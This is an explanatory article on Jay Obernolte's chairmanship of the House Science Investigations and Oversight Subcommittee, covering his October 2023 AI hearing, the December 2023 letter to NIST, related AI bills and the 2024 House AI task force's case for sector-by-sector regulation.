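# Jay Obernolte's chairmanship of the House Science Investigations and Oversight Subcommittee and his role in AI oversight

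## Who is Jay Obernolte, and what could the subcommittee's chairman do?

Jay Obernolte is a Republican US representative from California. In the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025), he chaired the Investigations and Oversight Subcommittee of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (the Science Committee). The subcommittee examines how federal science agencies do their work. During those two years, one of these agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took on much of the government's technical work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety. In 2024 Obernolte also co-chaired a bipartisan House task force on AI with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Congress passed no general AI law in that period, so members who wanted to influence AI policy worked mainly through hearings, letters and reports.

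Obernolte earned a bachelor's degree in engineering and applied science from the California Institute of Technology in 1992 and a master's in artificial intelligence from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1997. In 1990 he started FarSight Studios, a video game developer that he owns and where he serves as technical director. His master's degree predates the deep-learning methods behind today's AI systems by about fifteen years. It is better evidence that he can follow a technical witness than that he knows how a current language model works, though he has been involved with software all his adult life.

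Obernolte began his political career in Big Bear Lake, a mountain town in San Bernardino County, where he served on the city council and as mayor. He sat in the California State Assembly from 2014 to 2020 and entered Congress in January 2021. During this period he also earned a doctorate in public administration. His dissertation examined budget conflicts between the executive and legislative branches, a subject relevant to oversight work.

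Democrats held the House in his first term, the 117th Congress, and Obernolte served as the subcommittee's ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. A ranking member questions witnesses and can request some of his own, but the chairman picks the subjects. At least one hearing from those years was on a subject related to AI. The House Science Committee's *Hearings, Markups, & Events* lists a subcommittee hearing on 29 June 2022 about privacy and biometrics (identifying people by their faces, fingerprints and other bodily traits). Republicans won the House that November, and Obernolte became the subcommittee's chairman under the full committee's new chairman, Frank Lucas of Oklahoma.

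### What the gavel was worth

The Congressional Record's *Rules of the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* (2025) grants the subcommittee, in a single line, "general and special investigative authority" over everything in the committee's jurisdiction. The committee adopted these rules on 5 February 2025, just after Obernolte's time as chairman. House committees adopt rules every two years and mostly carry the old ones forward, so the 2025 text is a reasonable guide to his term, though it doesn't prove that every clause was the same then.

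The committee's four other subcommittees each have a list of subjects, followed by the words "relevant oversight". The Research and Technology Subcommittee's list includes NIST, the National Science Foundation, computing and technical standards. Investigations and Oversight has no list. It can look into anything the committee covers, but it isn't responsible for any class of bills. In practice, the full committee did the work on bills. The House Science Committee's *Committee Schedule* for May and June 2023 lists three markups, the sessions at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, and the full committee held all three. Obernolte could sponsor bills, as any member can, but the chairmanship gave him no additional power to do so.

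The chairmanship gave Obernolte the power to hold hearings. Under the rules printed in the Congressional Record, a chairman announces a hearing at least a week ahead. Witnesses file written statements two days before they appear, where practicable, and have five minutes each to summarize them. Members of the two parties then take turns asking questions for five minutes each, and the chairman may put witnesses under oath. After the hearing, members have ten days to send further questions in writing, and the answers go into the published record. Two members are a quorum for taking testimony, so a subcommittee chairman needs only one colleague present to get an agency official's answers on the record. The minority can insist on a day for its own witnesses.

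Between hearings, a chairman can write to an agency for documents or ask its officials for a briefing. These requests don't require a vote, but they create no legal duty to reply, and agencies sometimes leave them unanswered. In October 2026 Zoe Lofgren, the Science Committee's senior Democrat, was still demanding answers to old requests from the secretaries of commerce and energy, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Investigations and Oversight (119th Congress)*. On 28 October 2026 Democratic committee leaders asked frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. That request wasn't binding either. Requests from a majority-party chairman carry more weight, mainly because his party controls the subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents.

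Obernolte did not control the subpoena power. House rules allow a committee to delegate the power to issue subpoenas to its chair, as the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* explains, and that chair or a member designated by the committee must sign them. The Science Committee's chairman gained the power to issue subpoenas without the ranking member's agreement in 2015, which alarmed a researcher writing in Roll Call's *Checking the House Science Committee’s New Subpoena Power* (2015). The House rule gives subcommittee chairmen no such power. Obernolte would have needed Lucas to issue a subpoena, or his own subcommittee to vote for one with a majority present. Even a valid subpoena has limited force, since only the House can authorize its enforcement. Gibson Dunn's *Table of Authorities of House and Senate Committees* (2023), a law firm's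 guide to the 118th Congress, applies this limit to both committees and subcommittees.

He could not issue an official report on his own either, because every investigative or oversight report needs a majority vote of the full committee. The full committee's chairman also assigns members to the subcommittees and can keep any subject for the full committee. Under these rules, Obernolte was well placed to ask questions in public but had little power to force an answer.

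### Which agencies, and which AI questions

The subcommittee could oversee everything the Science Committee could. That included NASA, the National Science Foundation, NIST, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Department of Energy's research programs and laboratories, and research at the Environmental Protection Agency and in parts of the transportation and homeland security departments. The committee also has a standing duty to review all of the government's nonmilitary research and development. The House Science Committee's oversight plan for the 117th Congress treated that duty as extending beyond the subjects on which the committee can write law.

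Other committees still handled much of AI policy. The House sends each bill to the standing committees that cover its subjects, under Rule X in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. Consumer protection and most questions of commercial data privacy go to Energy and Commerce, where Obernolte also held a seat from 2023. Copyright goes to Judiciary, including the dispute over training AI models on protected works. Military AI goes to Armed Services, export controls on AI chips to Foreign Affairs, automated lending decisions to Financial Services, and the effects of AI on jobs largely to Education and the Workforce.

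Obernolte's subcommittee also shared oversight of government technology with another panel. The House Oversight Committee, which can investigate almost any part of the government, set up its own subcommittee on cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation at the start of the 118th Congress, according to the committee's *House Report 118-972*. If an agency bought a faulty AI system, that subcommittee was a more natural choice to investigate than Obernolte's.

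This left the Science Committee with research, measurement and standards, which are only part of AI policy. They were important in 2023 because the Biden administration gave so much of its AI work to NIST.

### NIST and its new work on AI

NIST is a laboratory and standards agency in the Commerce Department. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Its staff develop reliable ways to measure things, from the length of a machine part to the strength of an encryption method. They also write technical guidance and help industry agree on common standards. NIST is not a regulator, and its guidance is voluntary unless a regulator, legislature or contract makes it binding.

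In a law enacted in January 2021, Congress told NIST to write voluntary guidance on the risks of AI. NIST published it as the AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, about three weeks after the 118th Congress opened. The framework has four functions. "Govern" means deciding who is responsible for AI risks and what policies apply. "Map" means working out where a system will run and whom it could harm. "Measure" means testing for those harms and tracking them, and "manage" means deciding what to fix, what to accept and when to stop using the system. The framework has no pass mark, so two companies can both follow it and settle on very different amounts of risk. That makes it flexible enough for both a hospital and a bank to use, but hard to use as evidence that any given system is safe.

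President Biden added to NIST's duties with Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. He gave the agency 270 days to write a companion to the framework, covering generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), and guidelines for red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. Biden also invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilization, to direct the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models, including the results of their red-team tests. The interim threshold for most models was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than three weeks after the 118th Congress ended.

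The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after the order, and placed it at NIST to evaluate advanced models and develop methods for testing them. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. It had no power to stop a release. Because Congress had not created the institute by statute, a later administration could change it without a vote in Congress. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

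NIST, a measurement agency, had urgent new duties, short deadlines and an institute that no law defined, all of which an oversight chairman could examine. Obernolte took up some of these issues in a hearing in October 2023 and a letter to NIST that December.

### One AI hearing out of six

AI was nonetheless a small part of the subcommittee's agenda. The committee's published lists include at least six hearings the subcommittee held in the 118th Congress, alone or jointly with another subcommittee, and only one of the six was about AI.

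The earliest of these hearings, on 10 May 2023, was a joint session with the Energy Subcommittee on how the Department of Energy was carrying out three large spending laws of 2021 and 2022. Two more targeted the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that coordinates environmental policy. The first, on 20 September 2023, dealt with a regulatory requirement the council had proposed for federal contractors. The second, on 30 November, dealt with the council's choice of the Science Based Targets initiative, a private body that checks companies' plans for cutting emissions. Between those two, on 18 October, Obernolte's panel held the AI hearing jointly with the Research and Technology Subcommittee. The majority's low opinion of the council is clear from the titles in the House Science Committee's *Hearings*, one of which calls its selection of the initiative "meritless".

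The subcommittee held two hearings in 2024. The first, on 29 February, examined the danger that electric vehicle fires pose to firefighters. The House Science Committee's *Examining the Risk* (2024) lists the witnesses as the fire chief of San Bernardino County, Obernolte's home county, and a battery-safety specialist from UL Research Institutes, a safety science organization. The second, on 13 June, covered California's locomotive rules and their effect on the national rail network. The House Science Committee's *Hearings* lists it under a title that begins "Environmentalism Off the Rails".

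Five of the six hearings were about energy, transport or the environment. Correspondence from late 2024 had a similar focus. The House Science Committee's *Subcommittee on Investigations and Oversight* shows committee leaders questioning NOAA in September about its data on weather disasters, and pressing the Department of Energy in December over its pause on approvals for liquefied natural gas exports. A Republican majority facing a Democratic administration had reasons to spend its oversight time on climate and energy rules, where the parties were much further apart than on NIST's AI work.

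The small count also reflects how the Science Committee divided its work. The full committee questioned NIST about its budget on 10 May 2023 and about its priorities on 22 May 2024. The House Science Committee list assigns the 6 February 2024 hearing on what AI could do for scientific discovery to the Research and Technology Subcommittee and the Energy Subcommittee. Obernolte could take part in full committee hearings as a member, so his chairmanship is a poor measure of the time he spent on AI.

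### The change of chairs in 2025

Republicans kept the House in the November 2024 election, and Brian Babin of Texas succeeded Lucas as chairman of the Science Committee. Quiñones (2025) reported in *Science Committee announces energy, environment leaders* on 31 January that Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican who entered the House in 2023, was taking over Investigations and Oversight. In a statement published on 4 February in *Congressman McCormick Appointed Chairman of Oversight and Investigations Subcommittee* (Rep. Rich McCormick's office, 2025), McCormick named NASA, the National Science Foundation and NIST among the agencies he looked forward to working with. His hearings have included one on threats to federally funded research in March 2025. The House Science Committee's *Subcommittee on Investigations and Oversight* also lists one on research security in December 2025 and one on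 grant fraud in June 2026.

Obernolte became chairman of the Research and Technology Subcommittee, where he would "lead on AI and Innovation", according to the headline on his office's *Rep. Jay Obernolte Named Chairman of Key Science Subcommittee* (2025). The new post suited his interests better. As chairman of Investigations and Oversight he could ask NIST what it was doing about AI, but his new subcommittee had jurisdiction over NIST, and so over bills to change what the agency does.

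## What did Obernolte examine about federal AI policy as chairman?

As chairman, Obernolte examined federal AI policy mainly through an October 2023 hearing on managing AI risks and a letter that December about how NIST planned to fund AI safety research. In 2024 he also asked for more money for the AI Safety Institute and backed bills to expand NIST's work on AI, which any member of the House could have done.

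### The hearing of October 2023

On 18 October 2023, 12 days before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Obernolte held a joint hearing with Mike Collins, the Georgia Republican who chaired the Research and Technology Subcommittee. The House Science Committee's *Joint Oversight & Investigations and Research & Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2023) lists four witnesses, none of whom represented a regulator or a developer of frontier models. Elham Tabassi led NIST's program on trustworthy AI. Michael Kratsios, a managing director at Scale AI, had been US chief technology officer under President Trump and would later return to the White House. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Caleb Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, which researches innovation policy.

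The House Science Committee's video *Oversight & Investigations Chair Jay Obernolte Delivers Remarks on AI Risk Management* (2023) shows Obernolte's opening remarks. Frank Lucas, the full committee's chairman, argued in *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas* (2023) that Congress should not rush to regulate before it knew what tools and resources the job required. He called NIST's risk framework smart and accused the White House of issuing "reports, bills of rights, and executive orders somewhat haphazardly" instead of building on it. He also objected to the Senate's confidential meetings with technology companies.

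In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, NIST's witness, Tabassi, described how little anyone could yet measure about AI. Tabassi said about 1,000 volunteers had joined a working group to adapt the AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI. An organization can't decide whether to deploy a system from its accuracy alone, because people can tolerate fewer errors where the consequences are worse. Each quality that NIST wants in a trustworthy system, such as security or fairness, needs its own tests. Fairness is especially hard to test because cultures disagree about what is fair. Tabassi called NIST's efforts vital but only a small part of the research required. The agency has tested fingerprint systems since the 1960s, but much of a chatbot's output can't be marked right or wrong the way a fingerprint match can.

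Kratsios wanted the government to finish its existing work first. In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, Kratsios (2023) said that agencies had carried out less than 40% of the 45 requirements in one AI law and two executive orders. The White House budget office, for example, had not yet published the required guidance for agencies on buying and using AI. Kratsios had a personal interest in the subject because he had helped design the strategy behind the two orders, which Trump had signed.

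He also presented the figure as more certain than it was. It comes from Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy* (2022), in which Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho looked for evidence that agencies had met each requirement and could publicly verify less than 40%. Agencies may have met other requirements without publishing evidence, so the true share could have been higher. The research was also ten months old by the time of the hearing.

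Kratsios recommended rules for each sector and use, with the strictest testing for the riskiest uses, such as medical diagnosis. That approach depends on agencies knowing which uses of AI they can already regulate, but the Stanford researchers also found that 88% of the agencies they examined had not provided a plan identifying their powers to regulate AI.

Stanford's researchers later tracked Executive Order 14110 as well, in Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. Of the requirements the White House claimed to have completed, they confirmed 11 of the 21 due within 90 days (52%) and, at 180 days, 49 of 69 (71%). These shares are not comparable with the earlier 40%, because they exclude requirements the White House had not claimed to complete. Still, the researchers judged that agencies had made swift progress and reported it better. Agencies' compliance with the law is a natural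 subject for an oversight subcommittee, but Obernolte's panel held no second AI hearing to pursue it.

In *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender*, Bender (2023) called "artificial intelligence" a marketing term and asked members to talk about automation instead, specifically who is automating what, who benefits, and who answers for the harm. She argued that ChatGPT only produces likely next words, and that people see understanding in the output because they instinctively imagine a speaker behind any fluent text. She also argued that talk of existential risk drew attention away from present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the replacement of skilled jobs with insecure ones. She wanted companies to disclose when they use automation and what data they train on. She also wanted a person or organization to be accountable for every output, and people harmed by automated systems to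 have a remedy.

Her description of language models gave little idea of what they would soon be able to do, but the remedies don't depend on that description. For example, someone refused a loan by software needs a way to appeal whether or not the software understands anything.

Watney's subject was research money. Companies were already spending heavily on AI, but Watney (2023), in *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, argued that they had too little reason to pay for certain kinds of research. A company gains more from a new product than from a general understanding of how models reach their answers, and it can choose the benchmarks that flatter its own model. He proposed four priorities for federal funding:

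- interpretability, the study of how a model produces its outputs, perhaps on the scale of the Human Genome Project
- defensive cybersecurity, including ways to stop foreign governments from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model)
- benchmarks, with public rankings like the ones NIST runs for face recognition
- methods for training models without exposing the personal data they learn from

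Watney argued more broadly that regulators can only require what is technically possible. If nobody can tell why a model's output led to someone being denied parole, a rule requiring an explanation will lead to either a made-up explanation or a ban on the model. Research therefore gives regulators more rules to choose from. It can also be used as a reason to delay rules indefinitely, since some of the research is never finished.

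MeriTalk reported that the witnesses praised the federal government's work so far and wanted more of it, but it quoted only Tabassi and Kratsios, and the description fits them better than Bender. The witnesses disagreed most sharply over which risks deserved attention. Bender wanted Congress to focus on what people were already doing with automated systems. Watney also worried about what the most capable models might enable, such as attacks that paralyze a regional power grid. Kratsios thought the government should assess the risks of frontier models and suggested that the Energy Department's laboratories do it. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department gave much of that work to the new AI Safety Institute at NIST.

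They agreed more about the value of testing. Tabassi and Kratsios both wanted it to depend on how people would use a system, and Watney wanted public benchmarks so that companies could not pick their own. Kratsios said his employer, Scale AI, tested and fine-tuned models for nearly all the leading developers, so rules that required more testing would probably have brought it more customers. Members had reason to discount his enthusiasm a little, though that doesn't make him wrong.

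### The letter to NIST

On 14 December 2023, Obernolte and five other committee leaders wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, to question how the six-week-old institute would spend its money. Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, the full committee's ranking member, led the effort, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023). The other signers were the chairmen and ranking members of the two subcommittees that had held the October hearing: Obernolte and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina for Investigations and Oversight, and Collins and Haley Stevens of Michigan for Research and Technology. The letter was not a separate investigation by Obernolte's subcommittee.

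NIST planned to pay outside organizations for AI safety research but had not publicly announced the awards or a competition for them. The signers asked for a briefing on how the institute would work and use its funds, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023). They expected NIST to hold its partners to the scientific standards that apply to other federally funded research.

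Much of the letter criticized the field that NIST was about to fund. The members wrote that its findings were "often self-referential", that researchers did not revise them enough in response to outside experts, and that researchers disagreed about definitions and even about what the field covered. Good tests of trustworthiness for successive generations of language models could take years to develop, they argued, and NIST's work "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right". Tabassi had made the same point more mildly in October. Because Executive Order 14110 set the deadlines, the members were also criticizing Biden's timetable.

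The letter did not name the planned recipient. A news story from that month, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, identified it as the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization. RAND had ties to the AI industry and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. A footnote in the letter did cite an October 2023 RAND report on whether language models could help someone plan a biological attack.

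The members were right that the report's early evidence was thin. RAND had published preliminary findings without identifying the models it tested, so other researchers could not repeat the work. In January 2024 RAND published fuller results, which showed no statistically significant difference in viability between the attack plans of teams that used a language model and those of teams with only the internet. RAND deserves some credit for publishing a result that made its earlier warning less alarming.

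The letter was in some tension with what the same two subcommittees had heard in October. Watney had urged agencies to fund AI research jointly with philanthropies and companies, and to make more use of a flexible contracting power that Congress had recently given NIST. An agency that follows this advice will have partners with interests in AI, because few other people have the expertise. Open competition lets rivals see the terms and apply, though it doesn't remove those interests.

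A NIST spokesperson confirmed that the agency had received the letter and told reporters that it would reply "through the appropriate channels", AIPressRoom reported. NIST added that it was exploring a competitive process and had not made any decisions, according to the copy of the RAND story on Techno Artists News (2023). On 19 December, NIST asked the public for advice on evaluating and red-teaming AI models. This was probably because Executive Order 14110 had already required NIST to write guidance on those subjects, rather than because of the letter. No public account establishes whether the members got their briefing, or whether NIST opened the awards to competition, dropped them or made them as planned.

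### A mistaken citation

The letter also contained a scientific error. As an example of poor research, the members pointed to the claim that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. They wrote that other researchers had "debunked" the claim, but the paper they cited had tested something else.

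Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft made the claim in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (March 2023). They gave an early version of GPT-4 problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other subjects, and concluded that one could reasonably see it as an early, incomplete form of AGI. Other researchers had reported that small models failed completely at certain tasks while larger ones abruptly succeeded. The members cited Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, who asked in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (April 2023) whether abilities really appear suddenly as models grow.

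Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that the jump often came from how researchers scored the tasks. Suppose a model must get five digits right to answer a sum, and researchers give credit only for a perfect answer. If the model has an independent chance *p* of getting each digit right, its chance of a perfect answer is *p*<sup>5</sup>. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, that chance rises from about 3% to 17% to 59%, so the score seems to jump even though the model has improved steadily. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers from OpenAI's older GPT-3 models, much of the apparent jump disappeared.

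None of this tested how capable or how general GPT-4 was. A model can acquire broad abilities gradually, which is compatible with the Stanford result. The members could have made the better criticism that the Microsoft paper was hard to reproduce, though that is a much weaker charge than "debunked". Bubeck and colleagues described their method as somewhat subjective and informal, and they used an early version of GPT-4 that outsiders could not access. Microsoft was also OpenAI's main investor.

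Progress since then has made the word look worse. AI systems now often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day, and they have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. This suggests that Bubeck and colleagues were right to take GPT-4's breadth seriously, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4 was an early AGI, which depends partly on the definition. The error was awkward in a letter about scientific rigor, but it didn't affect the members' complaint about undisclosed awards.

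### Money and bills in 2024

Obernolte questioned how the institute would spend its money, but he still wanted it to have more. On 22 February 2024, ten weeks after the letter to NIST, he and Stevens led a request to the House Appropriations Committee for an additional $10 million to establish the institute. The money would pay for specialists in red-teaming and in evaluating what models can do, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). It would also support a joint research center and the institute's consortium of outside organizations. Four senators, two from each party, had sent a matching request in January, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024).

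Obernolte was the only one of the December letter's three Republican signers who also signed this one. The letter wasn't an act of the subcommittee, and Lucas and Collins may have had ordinary reasons for not signing. Still, his signature is good evidence that he did not mean the December criticism as an argument against the institute. Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute in its March 2024 spending law. Because requests came from both chambers, there is no way to tell how much his letter mattered. The sum was small even for NIST, which had a maintenance backlog of more than $1.1 billion, according to the agency's figures in written answers published by the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024).

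On 11 September 2024 the full Science Committee approved nine AI bills by voice vote, including H.R. 9497, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which Obernolte had introduced. The bill would have written the institute's work into law by creating a center at NIST to research and evaluate the reliability and safety of AI systems, with voluntary participation by companies. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* (2024) strongly endorsed it. The group campaigned for AI safety legislation, so its support suggests that even some advocates of stricter rules saw value in a center that relied on voluntary participation.

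Two weeks later the committee took up a narrower bill on AI flaws and incidents, the U.S. Congress' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), H.R. 9720. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, had introduced it on 20 September with Obernolte and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. The bill mainly called for NIST to update the National Vulnerability Database, its public catalogue of known software flaws, to cover AI systems, and to study whether the country needed a voluntary system for reporting AI security and safety incidents.

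Updating the database to cover AI models is difficult. A typical entry describes a flaw in a particular version of a program, which the maker can usually fix with a patch. If a cleverly worded request bypasses a model's safeguards, there may be no faulty line of code to repair, and the same request may work on several companies' models. NIST also had a backlog in 2024, with thousands of new database entries awaiting analysis. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) put the bill's cost at about $3 million over five years, which Congress would have had to appropriate separately.

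Axios' *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024) described the bill as directing NIST to support incident reporting with the Department of Homeland Security. The official summary in the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* described a more modest role, in which NIST would "study the need" for such reporting and no company would have to report anything.

The committee approved H.R. 9720 by voice vote on 25 September 2024, and Obernolte promised to fight for time on the House floor. The bill never got a floor vote, and AIP's *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* lists the committee's approval as the last action. H.R. 9497 also stalled, and both bills lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. As chairman of Investigations and Oversight, Obernolte had no control over the House schedule. MeriTalk reported that after the institute was renamed in 2025,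 he planned another bill to make it permanent.

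## What case did Obernolte and the 2024 House task force make for regulating AI sector by sector?

Obernolte argued that the danger of an AI system depends mainly on what people use it for. He therefore wanted the agencies that already oversee fields such as medicine and aviation to regulate AI in those fields, and wanted a central technical body to help them test it. The bipartisan House task force he led in 2024 came to the same conclusion, but it did not settle how far Congress should override state AI laws.

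### Obernolte's argument

In May 2023, Obernolte (2023) wrote in *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI* that the real risks of AI were "far more abstract, but still equally concerning" compared with the killer robots of science fiction. He told Fox News that even the prominent people asking for regulation could not say exactly what they feared. He thought that until lawmakers knew what harm they wanted to prevent, a permit system for AI developers would only pass the problem to regulators who didn't know either. He believed the European Parliament was about to make that mistake.

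The European Union's 2024 AI law is closer to Obernolte's position than this suggests. It doesn't require AI developers in general to get a license. It bans a few uses, sets duties for high-risk ones and lets the makers of many high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Obernolte also wants rules to get stricter as the risk rises. The larger difference is that the EU put its rules for all sectors into one law and added duties for general-purpose models, whatever people use them for.

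Obernolte thinks regulators should look at the finished product, because they can't judge from the model alone how much harm it could do. He told MeriTalk that a model could be unacceptably risky in a pacemaker and benign in a video game: "Same model, two different deployments, completely different risk profiles."

If the risk of AI depends on how it is used, the regulator needs to understand that use. Obernolte likes to ask whether it would be easier to teach the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about AI or to teach a new AI agency everything the FDA knows about patient safety. By the end of 2024 the FDA had authorized about 1,000 medical devices that use AI, so it already had some experience with the technology. A new agency would have to hire its own specialists in medicine, aviation and finance, and a company making an AI medical device could have to answer to two regulators.

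Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two critics of AI licensing, made a similar argument in an essay for the Federalist Society. They accepted that gathering technical experts in one place might have some benefit. But they argued that dozens of agencies already have the knowledge to decide whether and how to regulate a particular use, and that an agency covering every use of AI would be regulating the whole economy. They also warned that an AI regulator would come to serve the companies it oversees. That is a weaker reason to prefer existing agencies, because they also deal with the same companies year after year.

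Licensing would also favor large companies. Applying for a permit costs much the same whether the applicant has five employees or 50,000, and only the larger company already has a compliance department. But sectoral regulation spares a small firm this cost only if the firm works in a low-risk field. A startup that makes a diagnostic device still has to satisfy the FDA.

The last part of the argument is that the separate regulators need a central body to support them. In WTOP's *Road to Responsible AI* (2024), Obernolte called this a "hub and spoke" approach. The sector agencies are the spokes, and he wanted the AI Safety Institute at NIST to act as the hub by developing tests they could all use. In Nextgov's *Forthcoming House AI report will call for incremental regulation* (2024), he said sectoral regulation would work only "if we empower those sectoral regulators with the resources and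 tools" they need. His plan therefore depends on Congress spending money to give the agencies more resources and tools than they had in 2024.

### One model in two products

At the October 2023 hearing, Kratsios contrasted AI that helps diagnose disease with AI that recommends films. One developer could supply the same general-purpose model to two companies, one for each purpose, and both products could be wrong 5% of the time.

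For the film service, this means that one suggestion in 20 is bad and the viewer turns the film off. No federal agency has to approve the product, but some general laws apply. The Federal Trade Commission can act if the company deceives its customers, and a 1988 law restricts the disclosure of people's viewing records.

The other company's product looks for cancer in medical scans. Out of 10,000 patients, say 100 have cancer. The product finds 95 of them and misses five, who may go untreated. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 healthy patients, which is 495 people. Only 95 of the 590 people it flags, or about 16%, have cancer. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people it flags, because a second scan is a small burden for a healthy person but unnecessary surgery is a serious harm.

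The FDA's staff deal with these questions for all kinds of diagnostic products. A manufacturer states what its device is for, and the FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. The riskiest usually need clinical evidence and full approval. For most devices in the middle class, the manufacturer only has to show that its product is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. Nearly all the AI devices authorized so far took that route. The FDA mostly reviews the company's evidence instead of running its own tests. The cancer product would still face far more scrutiny than the film service.

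As the example shows, Obernolte's approach uses the sector to determine which agency is in charge and the risk to determine how strict that agency should be. But the FDA reviews the cancer product, not the developer's other work. If the developer changes the underlying model, the device company has to find out whether its product still works. In December 2024 the FDA issued guidance that lets device makers get some planned changes approved in advance, but this is less helpful when another company decides on the changes.

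### How House leaders set up the task force

Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries, not Obernolte's subcommittee, created the task force on 20 February 2024. According to the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024), each leader appointed 12 members from the committees that deal with AI, with Obernolte as chair and Lieu as co-chair. The leaders asked for a report with guiding principles, recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals. The task force would not write legislation itself, as GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force* noted.

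The House was partly catching up with the Senate, where then-Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had held private AI forums in 2023. Thierer, a witness before the task force, said on Lawfare that the House "kind of got overtaken by events" and that its leaders decided to do their own thing.

At least seven of the 24 members also sat on the Science Committee: Republicans Obernolte, Darrell Issa, Scott Franklin and Rich McCormick, and Democrats Suzanne Bonamici, Haley Stevens and Valerie Foushee. Stevens and Foushee had joined Obernolte in signing the December 2023 letter to NIST about AI. The Science Committee's two leaders, Lucas and Lofgren, were not on the task force. Seven of its members, including both co-chairs, came from California, where many of the leading AI companies are based.

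Lieu, by contrast, had called for a dedicated agency to regulate AI in a January 2023 *New York Times* essay, although he thought a commission should first study how to set one up. The report favored existing agencies, as Obernolte already did, so Lieu's support for it is better evidence of a compromise between the parties than Obernolte's.

The task force held 25 hearings and roundtables over ten months with industry, civil society and government officials, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress*. Obernolte told WTOP that members went through a "parade of horribles", a list of possible harms, to work out which ones the government had a responsibility to prevent. Some sessions were closed, like the Senate meetings Lucas had criticized in October 2023. Members and witnesses may speak more frankly in private, but outsiders can't tell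 which evidence persuaded anyone. Issa told Bloomberg Government that Obernolte didn't push his own conclusions and encouraged colleagues to learn for themselves, but the task force still reached the same conclusions as Obernolte, at least on how to regulate.

### What the December 2024 report recommended

The task force published its report on 17 December 2024, less than three weeks before the 118th Congress ended. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) gives its length as 273 pages, 253 of them numbered. The report has 15 chapters, 66 findings and 89 recommendations, according to its own text as quoted in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024). Some accounts, including ANSI's *House AI Task Force Report Offers Recommendations for AI Policy* (2024), count 85 recommendations.

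Task force members agreed on seven principles. Congress should determine whether AI has created a new problem or only a new version of an old one. It should also promote innovation, protect people from AI's risks, help the government use AI well, rely on sector regulators, move in small steps and keep humans at the center of policy. The first principle matters most for sectoral regulation. A bank that discriminates against loan applicants breaks the law whether a person or a model turns them down, so Congress may need to help the regulator detect the offense without passing a new law.

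The task force recommended giving agencies the tools and expertise to deal with AI in their own fields. It did not recommend creating an AI regulator or licensing developers. For finance, it suggested that Congress consider regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules.

Members were much less definite about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. They described several options without choosing one. Congress could set a federal floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. It could also preempt state law on some subjects but not others. The task force's only recommendation on preemption was to study the federal and state rules that already affect AI. Obernolte had a clearer preference. In Route Fifty's *Lawmaker favors ‘issue by issue’ approach to AI regulation* (2025), he said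 that Congress should decide issue by issue and that broad minimum or maximum standards could themselves produce a patchwork of state laws. With a floor, for instance, each state could add its own requirements. When preemption became the main dispute over AI in Congress in 2025, he could cite little from the report to support his position.

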